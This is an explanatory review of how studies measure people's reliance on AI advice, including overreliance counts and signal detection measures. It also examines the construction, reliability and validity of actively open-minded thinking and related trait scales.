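# Open-mindedness and critical-thinking scales in studies of how people rely on AI

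## Measuring reliance on AI and measuring a trait

Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction run experiments on how people use advice from AI systems, especially when the advice is wrong. Many of these experiments include a short questionnaire or test of the participant's habits of thought. Some measure actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for evidence against one's own view and revising it when the evidence calls for it. Others measure need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking), cognitive reflection (solving puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer), or the inclination to question and check claims. The researchers then test whether the score predicts who falls for bad advice. The value of a finding such as "people high in need for cognition resisted faulty AI" depends on how well the study measured both the behaviour and the trait.

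In a fairly typical experiment, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short reasoning puzzles. Of the participants, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 had a chatbot in the survey window that they could consult or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short rationale. Participants typed their own final answers. Afterwards they filled in short scales of trust in AI, need for cognition and need for closure (the wish for a definite answer), and took a two-minute intelligence test.

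Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which they never consulted it.

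Researchers add these scales to studies of AI reliance for two reasons. First, one participant may copy every wrong answer while another overrides them all, and a trait might explain some of that variation. If it does, including it in the analysis as a covariate, a variable that accounts for part of the variation, makes the estimate of the AI's effect more precise. Second, an average can hide that some people gain and others lose from the same design. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal-finance decision with one that withheld advice on some of them. Withholding advice made people who saw themselves as experts more likely to accept the advice they did get, and tended to make the others less likely to accept it. Self-rated expertise is a moderator here, a variable on which the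 size of an effect depends.

### What people do with advice

Reliance in this literature means behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as something a person does, not a feeling or an attitude. People may use a system to save time even if they do not much trust it, or trust one mainly because it agrees with them, so a trust rating cannot replace a count of what they did.

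Unlike most researchers, Shaw and Nave did not collect a first answer before introducing the chatbot. In the usual sequence, which psychologists call the judge–advisor framework, a person answers, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used such a sequence. Collecting the first answer lets researchers calculate several more counts, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of them.

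| Outcome | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking rate | Trials with a request for advice ÷ trials with advice on offer | What the person did with the advice |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | Whether the person would have given that answer anyway |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ trials on which the first answer differed from it | Whether the advice was right |
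| Accuracy on wrong-advice trials | Right final answers ÷ trials with wrong advice | Whether the person resisted the advice or simply knew the answer |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes to right advice ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | What happens when the advice is wrong |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | What happens when the advice is right |

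Agreement with an AI's advice is hard to interpret. Suppose a person first answers "true", the AI recommends "true", and the person submits "true". *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such a trial reveals nothing about reliance. If "true" is wrong, researchers who look only at the final answer record overreliance even though the advice changed nothing, while researchers who count only conflicts between the first answer and the advice drop the trial. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies taking each approach and two using another scheme, so two papers can report different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour. The same ambiguity affects Shaw and Nave's 79.8%. Their chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that also tempt unaided people, so some participants would presumably have given them without the chatbot.

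Accuracy on wrong-advice trials has a different weakness, because participants can score well by spotting the AI's error, by never opening the chatbot, or by being good at puzzles. A trait correlated with puzzle skill will predict accuracy on these trials even if it is unrelated to how people treat advice.

All of these counts suit questions with a known answer and advice that a person accepts or rejects whole, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes them a poor fit for chatbots. A user may accept half of a chatbot's reply, or adopt its framing but reject its conclusion. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, came closer to ordinary use by asking 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offering a ready-made AI plan for each. They measured reliance by the similarity between the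 AI's text and the participant's. That score shows only how much people borrowed, but the researchers had also deleted one key step from every AI plan, which made it possible to see whether people checked the advice. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended not to notice the missing step.

### Following less and following well

Suppose a warning label cuts the share of wrong AI answers that people follow from 80% to 41%, but also raises the share of right answers they reject from 10% to 41%. People have become more suspicious and hardly any better at telling good advice from bad, which the first change alone would not show.

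Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two things. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice by treating the following of right advice as a hit and the following of wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is then

d′ = z(follow rate when the advice is right) − z(follow rate when the advice is wrong)

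The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A person who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whether that person follows all of it or hardly any. The general leaning is the bias, c:

c = −½ × [z(follow rate when right) + z(follow rate when wrong)]

A negative c means that a person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it. The table illustrates the measures with three invented users. Its last two columns assume that each question has only two possible answers, so a person who rejects the advice gives the other answer.

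| User | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | −1.06 | 55% | 83% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| C | 59% | 41% | 0.46 | 0 | 59% | 59% |

User C is user A after seeing the warning label. C's overreliance is roughly half of A's, but their d′ is nearly the same. A study that reported only the wrong-advice trials would put B and C close together and A far behind, even though only B is good at telling good advice from bad.

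The accuracy columns show that once the AI is right more than about 71% of the time, A gets more answers right than B by accepting more advice, despite being much worse at telling right advice from wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing people's use of AI, gives a formula for the best threshold for accepting advice, which depends on how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. On that account, overreliance is a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion is one too strict. So a trait that goes with following less wrong advice may or may not go with better decisions, depending on what happens to the right advice and how often the AI is right.

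Real data can show weak discrimination whether people lean toward the AI's answers or their own. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When the AI's answer differed from theirs and was right, people adopted it 34% of the time. When it differed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people discriminated about as poorly as user A but leaned the other way. Shaw and Nave's follow rates give a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about −1.14. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, and differences in design probably explain much of the contrast. Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the AI's answer conflicted with a person's own judgment, while Shaw and Nave counted only puzzles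 on which people had chosen to ask the AI, often perhaps because they had no answer of their own.

Estimating d′ for one person is harder. A follow rate of 0% or 100% makes z infinite, and the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of follows and 1 to the number of trials. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, each participant saw about three or four puzzles where the AI's advice was wrong and consulted the AI on roughly half of them, which leaves about two trials. With the correction, someone who followed the AI both times gets a rate of 83%, and someone who followed it neither time gets 17%. Two trials are little evidence of whether a person is gullible. Shaw and Nave instead analysed all trials together in statistical models that allow for differences between participants and puzzles.

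### What a trait score consists of

Researchers can't observe need for cognition directly, so they write statements about it, called items, ask people how far each one applies to them, and average the answers. They use several items because answers to any single one also depend on things unrelated to the trait, such as an odd word or a passing mood. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018), in their primer *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, advise starting with at least twice as many items as the final scale needs and then dropping the weak ones.

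Some items describe the opposite of the trait ("I avoid tasks that take a lot of thought"), so researchers reverse the answers to these before averaging. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a study of people's beliefs about the benefits of AI on simple tasks, measured need for cognition with items scored from 1 to 5 and reversed the third and fourth by subtracting each answer from six. Reverse scoring keeps people who agree with everything from getting the highest score. On a five-item scale with two reversed items, someone who answers 5 to every item averages 3.4.

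Reliability is the consistency of the resulting score. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, reflects how strongly the items move together. If a scale has k items and the average correlation between them is r, the standardised form of alpha is

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Boateng and colleagues give 0.70 as the common minimum for alpha and prefer 0.80 to 0.95. With an average correlation of 0.3 between items, three items produce an alpha of 0.56, five items 0.68 and eighteen items 0.89, so a scale can pass the minimum just by being long. A very short scale can reach a high alpha only if its items are close to paraphrases. For three items to reach 0.88, for example, their average correlation has to be about 0.71. Such a scale is consistent, but possibly because it covers something narrow. Panzeri, Klocek and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing measurement validity in clinical and dynamic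 psychology*, warn that asking one narrow question in many ways inflates alpha. Alpha also doesn't measure stability over time, which researchers check by giving the same people the scale again later (test–retest reliability).

A high alpha also does not prove that a scale measures one thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that would account for the correlations among the items. Each item gets a loading, roughly its correlation with a factor. An item with a loading below 0.30 shares less than a tenth of its variation with the factor, and Boateng and colleagues recommend keeping items with loadings of 0.40 or above. They also recommend testing the structure again on a new sample. If the items split into two factors, two quite different people can get the same total score.

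A scale can pass all of this and still measure something other than the trait in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that trait. A new measure of enjoying thought should correlate strongly with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and weakly with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the correlations among the trait measures all lay between −0.19 and 0.18, so the need-for-cognition scale was at least not duplicating the intelligence test. Weak correlations are ambiguous evidence, though, because a noisy scale correlates weakly with everything.

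### What "validated" certifies

Papers often describe a scale as validated, but psychologists disagree about what validity applies to. *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances* describes a split between those who think of it as a property of a test and those who think of it as a property of how researchers interpret the scores. The second view seems more useful for AI experiments because they seldom reproduce the conditions of the original validation. Researchers may cut a long scale to three or five items, recruit paid online workers, or ask the questions straight after a session with a misleading chatbot. Panzeri and colleagues hold that researchers must establish validity again for each new population, language and use. They add that no reliability coefficient can make up for items that respondents interpret in different ways.

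How much this matters in practice is disputed. In *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, Hussey and Hughes examined 26 scales in data from 144,496 experimental sessions. Judged by internal consistency alone, which was the usual practice, 88% of the scales looked good. When they also checked test–retest reliability, factor structure, and whether each scale worked the same way across age and gender groups, only one scale (4%) passed. A 2019 blog post, Replication Index's *hidden invalidity of personality measures*, called their claims false and objected that they had ignored convergent and discriminant validity. The objection is reasonable, because a scale can correlate with the measures it should and still fail a strict test of its structure. But a paper that reports only alpha, a measure of internal consistency, still gives little evidence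 that its scale is valid, because most scales pass that test.

Boateng and colleagues also list evidence of predictive validity, which is a score's ability to predict a behaviour it should predict. A high alpha, a clean factor structure and sensible correlations with other questionnaires do not establish whether people who score high on an open-mindedness scale will reject an AI's wrong answers and keep its right ones.

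## How the scales of open-mindedness were built

Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) began as a standard for judging how people think, and only later became a trait measured by questionnaire. Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the standard from the mid-1980s. As Janssen, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2020) summarise his account in *Psychometric properties of the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale*, good thinkers search more thoroughly when a question matters more, are only as confident as the amount and quality of their thinking supports, and are fair to possibilities other than the one they first favoured. "Active" means that they look for alternatives and contrary evidence instead of waiting for these to turn up.

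A decision made in seconds may well meet the standard when little is at stake, as in choosing a sandwich. Spending a week collecting arguments for a view one already holds does not meet it. Baron mostly studied this kind of thinking by asking people to evaluate examples of other people's thinking. In 1997 Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced a quicker method, in which people rate their agreement with statements about thinking from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). All the later AOT scales work in roughly this way.

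### The long questionnaire

Stanovich and West wrote some of the statements to match Baron's idea, such as "A person should always consider new possibilities." Stanovich and Toplak's history of the scale, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), lists the themes of these statements as reflection, attention to contrary evidence, interest in alternative explanations, and comfort with leaving a question open. The other statements came from existing questionnaires on dogmatism, absolutism, categorical thinking (sorting people and ideas into rigid classes) and openness to experience.

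The first pool had 56 items in eight groups. Stanovich and West totalled each person's answers within each group and analysed the totals. Six of the totals formed a single component, so the researchers merged those six groups into one score and dropped the groups on superstition and on imagining how things might have been. The resulting 47-item scale had an alpha of 0.88, but Janssen and colleagues point out that only three of the original eight groups were reliable. The flexible thinking group, which held the items closest to Baron's idea, had an alpha of 0.50. Because the analysis used only group totals, it could not show whether the items within a group belonged together.

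In 1999 Stanovich and two colleagues added nine items on what they called belief identification, the extent to which people treat their beliefs as part of who they are. One of these is "One should disregard evidence that conflicts with your established beliefs", and agreeing with it lowers the respondent's score. By 2007 the scale had 41 items, 30 of them reverse-scored, and an alpha of 0.83. This version became the most widely used.

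Stanovich, West and Toplak shortened the Actively Open-minded Thinking scale to 30 items, with a 16-item short form, for a 2016 battery of tests of rational thinking. Stanovich and Toplak write that they removed the items on dogmatism, absolutism and categorical thinking because these traits are related to closed-mindedness but do not define it. They cut items about enjoying puzzles because these were closer to need for cognition. They also removed a set of items on openness to other people's values, some of which a conservative or religious respondent could hardly answer in the high-scoring direction. The new items come from a scale that measures the wish to act for good reasons, such as "I like to think that my actions are motivated by sound reasons."

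### Four short versions

Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) used only seven items in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*. Baron had chosen the ones he thought closest to his own framework and most suitable for adults in general, since the long scale came from studies of college students. Respondents answer on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and the last four items are reverse-scored. One forward-scored item is "People should revise their beliefs in response to new information or evidence", and one reverse-scored item is "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness."

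Haran and colleagues also tested whether the short scale predicted behaviour. In their first study, 183 online participants estimated which type of object was the most common in a scatter they could view for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked. People with higher AOT scores looked more often and made better estimates, while need for cognition predicted neither. In a second study the researchers fixed the number of looks, and high scorers no longer made better estimates. The third study, on predicting American football results, is the most relevant to bad advice. High scorers collected more facts about the teams and made predictions that fitted those facts better. They did better than low scorers when the stronger team won, and worse when it lost. The score therefore seems to have predicted how much information people gathered and used, but not whether they could tell when it would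 mislead them.

Baron kept revising his own version. An eight-item form appeared in 2015, and by December 2021 he recommended 11 items with five answer options. The UBC Sauder School of Business lists them all in its online inventory of decision-making scales, under *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*. The 11-item version has more items about overconfidence and fewer about favouring one's own side, and it drops the item about trusting intuition. New statements include "People should search actively for reasons why they might be wrong" and, reverse-scored, "Being undecided or unsure is the result of muddled thinking."

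In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) deliberately limited their eight-item scale, AOT-E, to whether people think that beliefs should follow evidence, which is what the E stands for. Four items came from the belief-identification set, two from the general AOT items, and one each from the dogmatism and openness-to-values sets. Answers run from 1 to 6, and five items are reverse-scored, including "No one can talk me out of something I know is right." In two of their three studies, they replaced "beliefs" with "opinions".

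Stanovich and Toplak recommend a scale of 13 items, eight of them reverse-scored, with six answer options and no neutral point. Twelve items came from the 30-item version, and the thirteenth, "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions" (reverse-scored), dates from 1997. They removed the word "belief" because religious respondents may read it as referring to their faith (see the next section). The 13 items cover more than the AOT-E does, with statements about quick decisions, reasons and truth as well as evidence.

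All four short versions share four ideas, though the wording varies. Two are that people should consider evidence against their views and revise their views in response to new information. The other two, which are reverse-scored, are that people should hold on to their beliefs despite contrary evidence and that it is fine to disregard such evidence. Items expressing these ideas make up more than half of the 7-item scale, half of the AOT-E, and about a third of the 11-item and 13-item scales. The remaining items differ between versions.

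### Scoring one respondent

The table shows an invented respondent's answers to five of Stanovich and Toplak's items. For a reverse-scored item on a six-point scale, the score is seven minus the answer.

| Item | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People should revise their conclusions in response to relevant new information. | 6, agree strongly | 6 |
| A person should always consider new information. | 5, agree moderately | 5 |
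| Changing your mind is a sign of weakness. (reversed) | 3, disagree slightly | 4 |
| Intuition is the best guide in making decisions. (reversed) | 4, agree slightly | 3 |
| Coming to decisions quickly is a sign of wisdom. (reversed) | 5, agree moderately | 2 |

The scores add up to 20, an average of 4.0. If the researchers forgot to reverse the last three items, the average would be 4.6. Another respondent could average 4.0 by slightly agreeing with the two forward items and slightly disagreeing with the three reversed ones. That person has only mild opinions on all five items, while the respondent in the table strongly endorses revising conclusions but likes fast, intuitive decisions.

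It is also easy to score high. In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, 375 paid online workers averaged 69.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 19.2% scored at or below the midpoint. In such a sample, people classed as "low AOT" often mildly agree with the standards of good thinking rather than reject them.

### Reliability

Rearranging the formula for standardised alpha gives the average correlation between items that each published alpha implies, which makes scales of different lengths easier to compare.

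| Version | Items | Answer options | Alpha | Implied average correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanovich and West, 2007 | 41 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Haran and colleagues | 7 | 7 | 0.61 (Finland) | 0.18 |
| Baron, 2021 | 11 | 5 | 0.70 (US), 0.62 (Switzerland) | 0.18, 0.13 |
| AOT-E, Pennycook and colleagues | 8 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Stanovich and Toplak | 13 | 6 | 0.84 (projected from 12 items) | 0.30 |

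The alphas come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. The 41-item scale's respectable alpha is clearly due to its length, because its items hardly correlate with one another. The AOT-E has by far the most consistent items, at least partly because they all concern whether to hold on to a view. The alpha for the 13-item scale is projected from older data, collected with an earlier wording of the items.

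The figures for Baron's scale come from *The role of actively open-minded thinking* (Segrè Cohen, Bearth and Drummond Otten, 2025), which surveyed 613 Americans and 589 German-speaking Swiss about genome-edited food. Baron and his colleagues had reported an alpha of 0.86 for the same scale. Part of the problem was one item, which said that experts are willing to admit to being uncertain or not knowing the answer. It correlated negatively with the rest of the scale in both countries (−0.08 in the US and −0.13 in Switzerland), so people who scored higher on the other items were slightly less likely to agree with it.

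The wording probably explains this. The item originally referred to "true experts", so it was about who deserves to be called an expert. Segrè Cohen and colleagues dropped the qualifier after German speakers in a pretest found "real experts" unclear. Without it, the item describes how experts actually behave, and an open-minded person may well disagree with it. Baron's current version uses "genuine experts, those who are worthy of trust", and UBC Sauder notes that this wording correlates much better with the other items.

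The Swiss sample had a second weak item, "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues." It was practically unrelated to the other items in that sample (0.04, against 0.27 in the US), and Americans agreed with it considerably more than the Swiss did. The overall averages were close, at 3.8 in the US and 3.7 in Switzerland, but that small gap is hard to interpret because some items work differently in the two countries.

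### One trait or several

Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman (2018), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, gave the 41-item scale to 2,735 Finnish volunteers and analysed answers to individual items instead of totals for groups of items. They kept 17 items that each clearly belonged to one factor and compared several models of how those items fit together. They measured fit with the comparative fit index, which shows how much better a model fits than one in which all items are unrelated. A good model comes close to 0.95. A model with a single AOT factor reached only 0.65, while one with four correlated factors, with some items allowed to load on more than one, reached 0.91. Adding an overall factor above the four did not produce a good fit either. The results were similar in a second sample of 458 people.

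The four factors are called dogmatism, fact resistance, liberalism and belief personification, though a high score on each means more open-mindedness. Fact resistance concerns changing one's mind when the facts require it. Liberalism is mostly tolerance of other people's ways of life, and belief personification is about judging people by their opinions. The correlation between fact resistance and belief personification was only 0.08, which is very low for two parts of one trait. Fact resistance and liberalism also correlated with different things. People with more open-minded scores on fact resistance believed less in the supernatural (−0.44) but were no more socially competent (−0.04). Liberalism correlated with social competence (0.29) but not with supernatural belief (0.04).

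The 7-item scale also did badly in these data. Its alpha was 0.61, and a single-factor model of it had a fit index of 0.82. It correlated at only 0.60 with the 41-item scale, even though that scale includes all seven items, which raises the correlation. The 17-item version had an alpha of 0.75 and correlated at 0.91 with the 41-item scale, so Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman recommend it over the 7-item one for measuring AOT as a whole.

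Whether to follow that advice depends on what the scale is for. The 41 items came from many sources, and a short scale that keeps the same mixture also keeps its faults. Baron chose the seven items because they were close to his concept, and four of them belong to fact resistance, the factor closest to it. Stanovich and Toplak interpret the Finnish results similarly. They had since removed most of the items in three of the four factors, and the remaining factor accounted for most of the scale's predictive power. The low alpha is still a weakness, whichever concept one prefers.

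Janssen and colleagues, at Utrecht University and other Dutch institutions, asked the more basic question of whether adding up the answers ranks people on anything at all. They used Mokken scale analysis, which treats answers as ordered categories and doesn't assume that the step from "disagree slightly" to "agree slightly" is the same size as any other. Its coefficient, H, measures how strongly items go together as a share of the maximum possible, given how people answered each one. By convention, a total score is good enough for ranking people only if H is at least 0.3.

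Two groups of Dutch first-year students, 930 and 509 people, completed the 41 items. H was 0.105 in the first group and 0.100 in the second, and no item scored above 0.2. A search for a better subset found only clusters of two to five items and left more than half of the items in no cluster. Alpha was 0.81 and 0.80, which most researchers would have reported as good. The Finnish four-factor model did not fit well either. Janssen and colleagues conclude that no selection from the 41 items can validly rank people on AOT, so correlations between such scores and anything else are hard to interpret.

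One detail of their results suggests a possible cause. In both groups, the forward-worded statements about revising beliefs and considering contrary evidence clustered together, but the reversed statement about disregarding evidence did not join them, although it is nearly their opposite. A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce this pattern. If so, part of the problem is the mixture of forward and reversed items, which the newer scales also have.

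The Utrecht findings are serious evidence against the 41-item total, but all the participants were Dutch students at one institution who answered a translated version, and Janssen and colleagues call for a repeat in English. They also tested the old wording, and the AOT-E and the 13-item scale appeared later. The high alpha of the AOT-E suggests that its items would do much better on H, but does not prove it.

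### Intellectual humility

Intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong, is closely related to AOT, and a study may measure one and discuss the other. Two questionnaires are common. Elizabeth Krumrei-Mancuso and Steven Rouse published the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale in 2016, with 22 items in four parts: keeping one's ego separate from one's ideas, openness to revising one's views, respect for other people's views, and a lack of intellectual overconfidence. Mark Leary and colleagues published a general six-item scale in 2017, covering matters such as accepting that one's attitudes may be wrong and reconsidering opinions given new evidence.

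Most items on the short AOT scales state a rule for everybody ("People should…"), while the humility items are in the first person and describe what the respondent does or feels. Someone who agrees that people should revise their conclusions but admits to rarely doing so would score higher on AOT than on humility.

The longer humility scale also covers relations with other people, such as whether disagreement feels like a personal attack, much like the parts of the old AOT scale that later versions dropped. Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse also gave their participants the 41-item AOT scale, and Janssen and colleagues list its alpha in that study as 0.92. Because the content overlaps, humility should correlate clearly and positively with any AOT scale, but the size of the correlation probably depends on the version. The 41-item scale also covers how people treat each other, while the AOT-E shares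 little with the humility scale beyond the willingness to revise a view. A strong correlation with one version therefore does not justify treating humility and AOT as interchangeable in a study that used another.

### Comparing scores from different versions

Experiments on AI advice add questionnaires to a main task, which leaves little room for 41 statements, so their AOT scores will usually come from one of the short versions. Readers can't always easily tell which one from the paper. Janssen and colleagues found 36 studies up to early 2019 that used the 2007 scale or part of it. Twelve of them used a different selection of items, ranging from seven to 46 items, and the number of answer options ranged from four to seven. Some merged the AOT items with other questionnaires into a single score, and none tested the factor structure.

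Scores from the different formats are easy to convert to a common range. Pennycook and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible score, dividing by the distance between the lowest and the highest, and multiplying by 100. An average of 4.0 becomes 75 on a five-point scale, 60 on a six-point scale and 50 on a seven-point scale. Even after this conversion, scores may still differ because a neutral option in the middle can attract people who would otherwise have had to lean one way.

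Differences in reliability also distort comparisons, since noisier scales correlate more weakly with other measures. Suppose AOT has a true correlation of 0.30 with rejecting wrong AI advice, and the experiment measures rejections perfectly. The expected observed correlation is 0.30 times the square root of alpha, which is 0.23 for a scale with an alpha of 0.61 and 0.28 for one with an alpha of 0.87. In a small study, the weaker correlation could easily miss statistical significance, and readers might then conclude that open-mindedness mattered in one experiment but not the other.

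No formula corrects for differences in content between scales. The Finnish volunteers filled in the 41 items once, and Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman scored the same answers on both the 41-item and the 7-item scale. Trust in intuition correlated at −0.15 with the 41-item score and −0.38 with the 7-item score, which includes an item about intuition. Social competence correlated at 0.21 with the long scale and −0.10 with the short one. Pooling two such results under the label "AOT" in a meta-analysis would give an average close to zero, which would not describe either scale.

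## What scores for actively open-minded thinking measure

The newer AOT scales are more consistent than the 41-item questionnaire, but a consistent scale can still measure something other than open-minded thinking. High scorers might be less religious, more intelligent, more willing to believe official sources, or better at picking the answer that sounds wise. The scores also fail to predict the tendency to favour one's own side, a bias that open-minded thinking ought to prevent. These problems affect whether the scores can be used to measure how well people resist wrong advice.

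### "Beliefs", "opinions" and religious faith

Several studies using short AOT scales found that high scorers were much less religious. In 2013, for example, Piazza and Landy reported correlations between −0.58 and −0.70 with various measures of religiosity. These figures startled Stanovich and Toplak, who had run more than a dozen studies that measured both AOT and religiosity and had usually found correlations between −0.25 and −0.40. When they compared the scales, they found that items about revising beliefs made up 24% to 30% of their own versions, but 50% to 71% of the short scales behind the largest correlations.

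An item such as "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence" names no particular belief, so respondents have to supply one. A secular person may think of preferring Pepsi to Coke, while a religious person may think of faith in God and disagree with the item. Secular respondents might also hesitate if the item were about a commitment of their own, such as their vote against Donald Trump in 2020. Stanovich and Toplak admit that everyone who wrote the items was secular, and that they would have spotted the problem sooner if secular people had been the ones with lower scores.

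They then went back to older data and found that the belief-revision items correlated more strongly with religiosity than the other items did, while both kinds predicted superstition and conspiracy beliefs about equally well. Pennycook and colleagues tested the wording directly by randomly giving 539 Americans either the original AOT-E, which mentions "beliefs", or a version that mentions "opinions". The table shows how each version correlated with other measures.

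| Measure | AOT-E with "beliefs" | AOT-E with "opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Doubt about God (one question) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Traditional moral values | −0.37 | −0.17 |
| Conservative political opinions | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Belief in conspiracies | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Paranormal belief | −0.14 | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of scientific claims | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The correlation with religious belief halved. With about 220 people per version, a drop that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The scale predicted conspiracy beliefs and acceptance of science as well as before. Average scores rose from 56.7 to 65.5 out of 100, so people found it easier to be open-minded about opinions.

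However, the correlation with doubt about God hardly changed, and about a sixth of the participants skipped the longer scale of religious belief. Changing the sample affected the correlation with doubt about God much more than changing the wording did. Using the original wording, Pennycook and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.52 in an earlier study of paid online workers, who were mostly liberal, but it was 0.30 in the more representative sample. The "opinions" version also replaced "No one can talk me out of something I know is right" with a quite different item, so the two versions differ by more than one word.

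Nobody in this debate thinks the correlation is entirely an artefact. Stanovich and Toplak put the true figure between −0.20 and −0.30. Pennycook and colleagues accept that the original wording probably inflated the correlation, but they also suggest that items about beliefs may predict better, perhaps because people understand them more easily. In *Religion, cognitive style, and rational thinking* (2020), Baron suggests that many modern societies contain two cultural groups, one shaped by the Enlightenment and the other by older, often religious, traditions, and that they differ in both their beliefs and their ways of thinking. He also considers it plausible that open-minded thinking leads some people to give up religion. Both explanations could hold even if the correlation is inflated.

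In an experiment on AI advice, this wording could lower the scores of religious participants who would readily change their answer to a puzzle. If they also differed from other participants in age or schooling, and therefore in how they used the AI, researchers might attribute the difference in AI use to open-mindedness. Baron's 11-item scale still has two items about "beliefs", so the problem remains.

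Rewording the scale did not remove a similar problem with politics. In a third study, of 778 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues used only the "opinions" version, and scores correlated with acceptance of science at 0.46 among Democrats and 0.19 among Republicans. They considered whether the word "evidence" has become political, but noted that a test of reasoning puzzles was also a weaker predictor among Republicans. Whatever the reason, a link between AOT and behaviour found in an AI experiment with mostly liberal participants may be much weaker in the general population.

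### Endorsing a standard and meeting it

Because most AOT items state rules for everybody, someone can agree with all of them and still ignore contrary evidence. Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* that a score does not show whether people apply the standard to their own thinking, notice when a situation calls for it, or know how to apply it there. People may also agree with the items to make a good impression, which could be one reason average scores are so high.

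Their alternative is a situational judgment test, a format that psychologists developed mainly for hiring. Respondents read short descriptions of everyday situations and choose what they would do from three options, which earn one, two or three points. Psychology students wrote 61 scenarios, from which the researchers selected 20 and later 13. The final version has 16, and they cover three components of AOT:

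- **Quantity of search.** In one scenario, a person is thinking of leaving a fairly good job for a new one. The highest-scoring option involves the most effort to gather information first.
- **Direction of search.** A person without symptoms would like to avoid a risky operation, and a doctor agrees that it is unnecessary. The highest-scoring option is to look for evidence that this is wrong.
- **Confidence.** A person holds a strong opinion when new evidence appears against it. The highest-scoring option is to become less sure.

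In three Croatian samples, of 156, 379 and 128 people, scores on the test correlated with Baron's 11-item questionnaire at 0.41, 0.42 and 0.40. In a sample of 173 Americans the correlation was 0.27. Squared, these correlations mean that the two measures share about 17% of their variation in Croatia and 7% in the United States. Erceg and colleagues find this encouraging, since the two formats are so different and situational tests are rarely very reliable. They suggest that the American figure is lower because of cultural differences or because paid online participants skimmed the long scenarios. Even with a correlation of 0.4, many people could endorse open-mindedness on the questionnaire and then choose the closed-minded option on the test.

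So far, the situational test hasn't predicted other things better than the questionnaire does. In the sample of 379, people who scored higher on either measure were better at telling true headlines from false ones, less overconfident about their answers, and less inclined to believe in conspiracies, though the correlations were somewhat weaker for the situational test. When the researchers entered both measures into one model, the situational test added nothing significant for any of the three outcomes. So people's agreement with a standard, whatever its faults, seems at least as informative as their account of what they would do. The strongest evidence for the situational approach comes from 212 managers, whose scores on three of the direction-of-search scenarios correlated at 0.22 with their subordinates' ratings of how well they made decisions.

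Erceg and colleagues left out scenarios in which the person could consult an expert whose advice would clearly be better because, they explain, relying on one's own deliberation there can lead to a worse decision. This makes the scoring simpler, but it excludes the situation that matters most in research on AI advice, where the adviser may be more accurate than the user. In the scenarios they kept, the person who searches longest gets the most points. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the same habit might just waste time.

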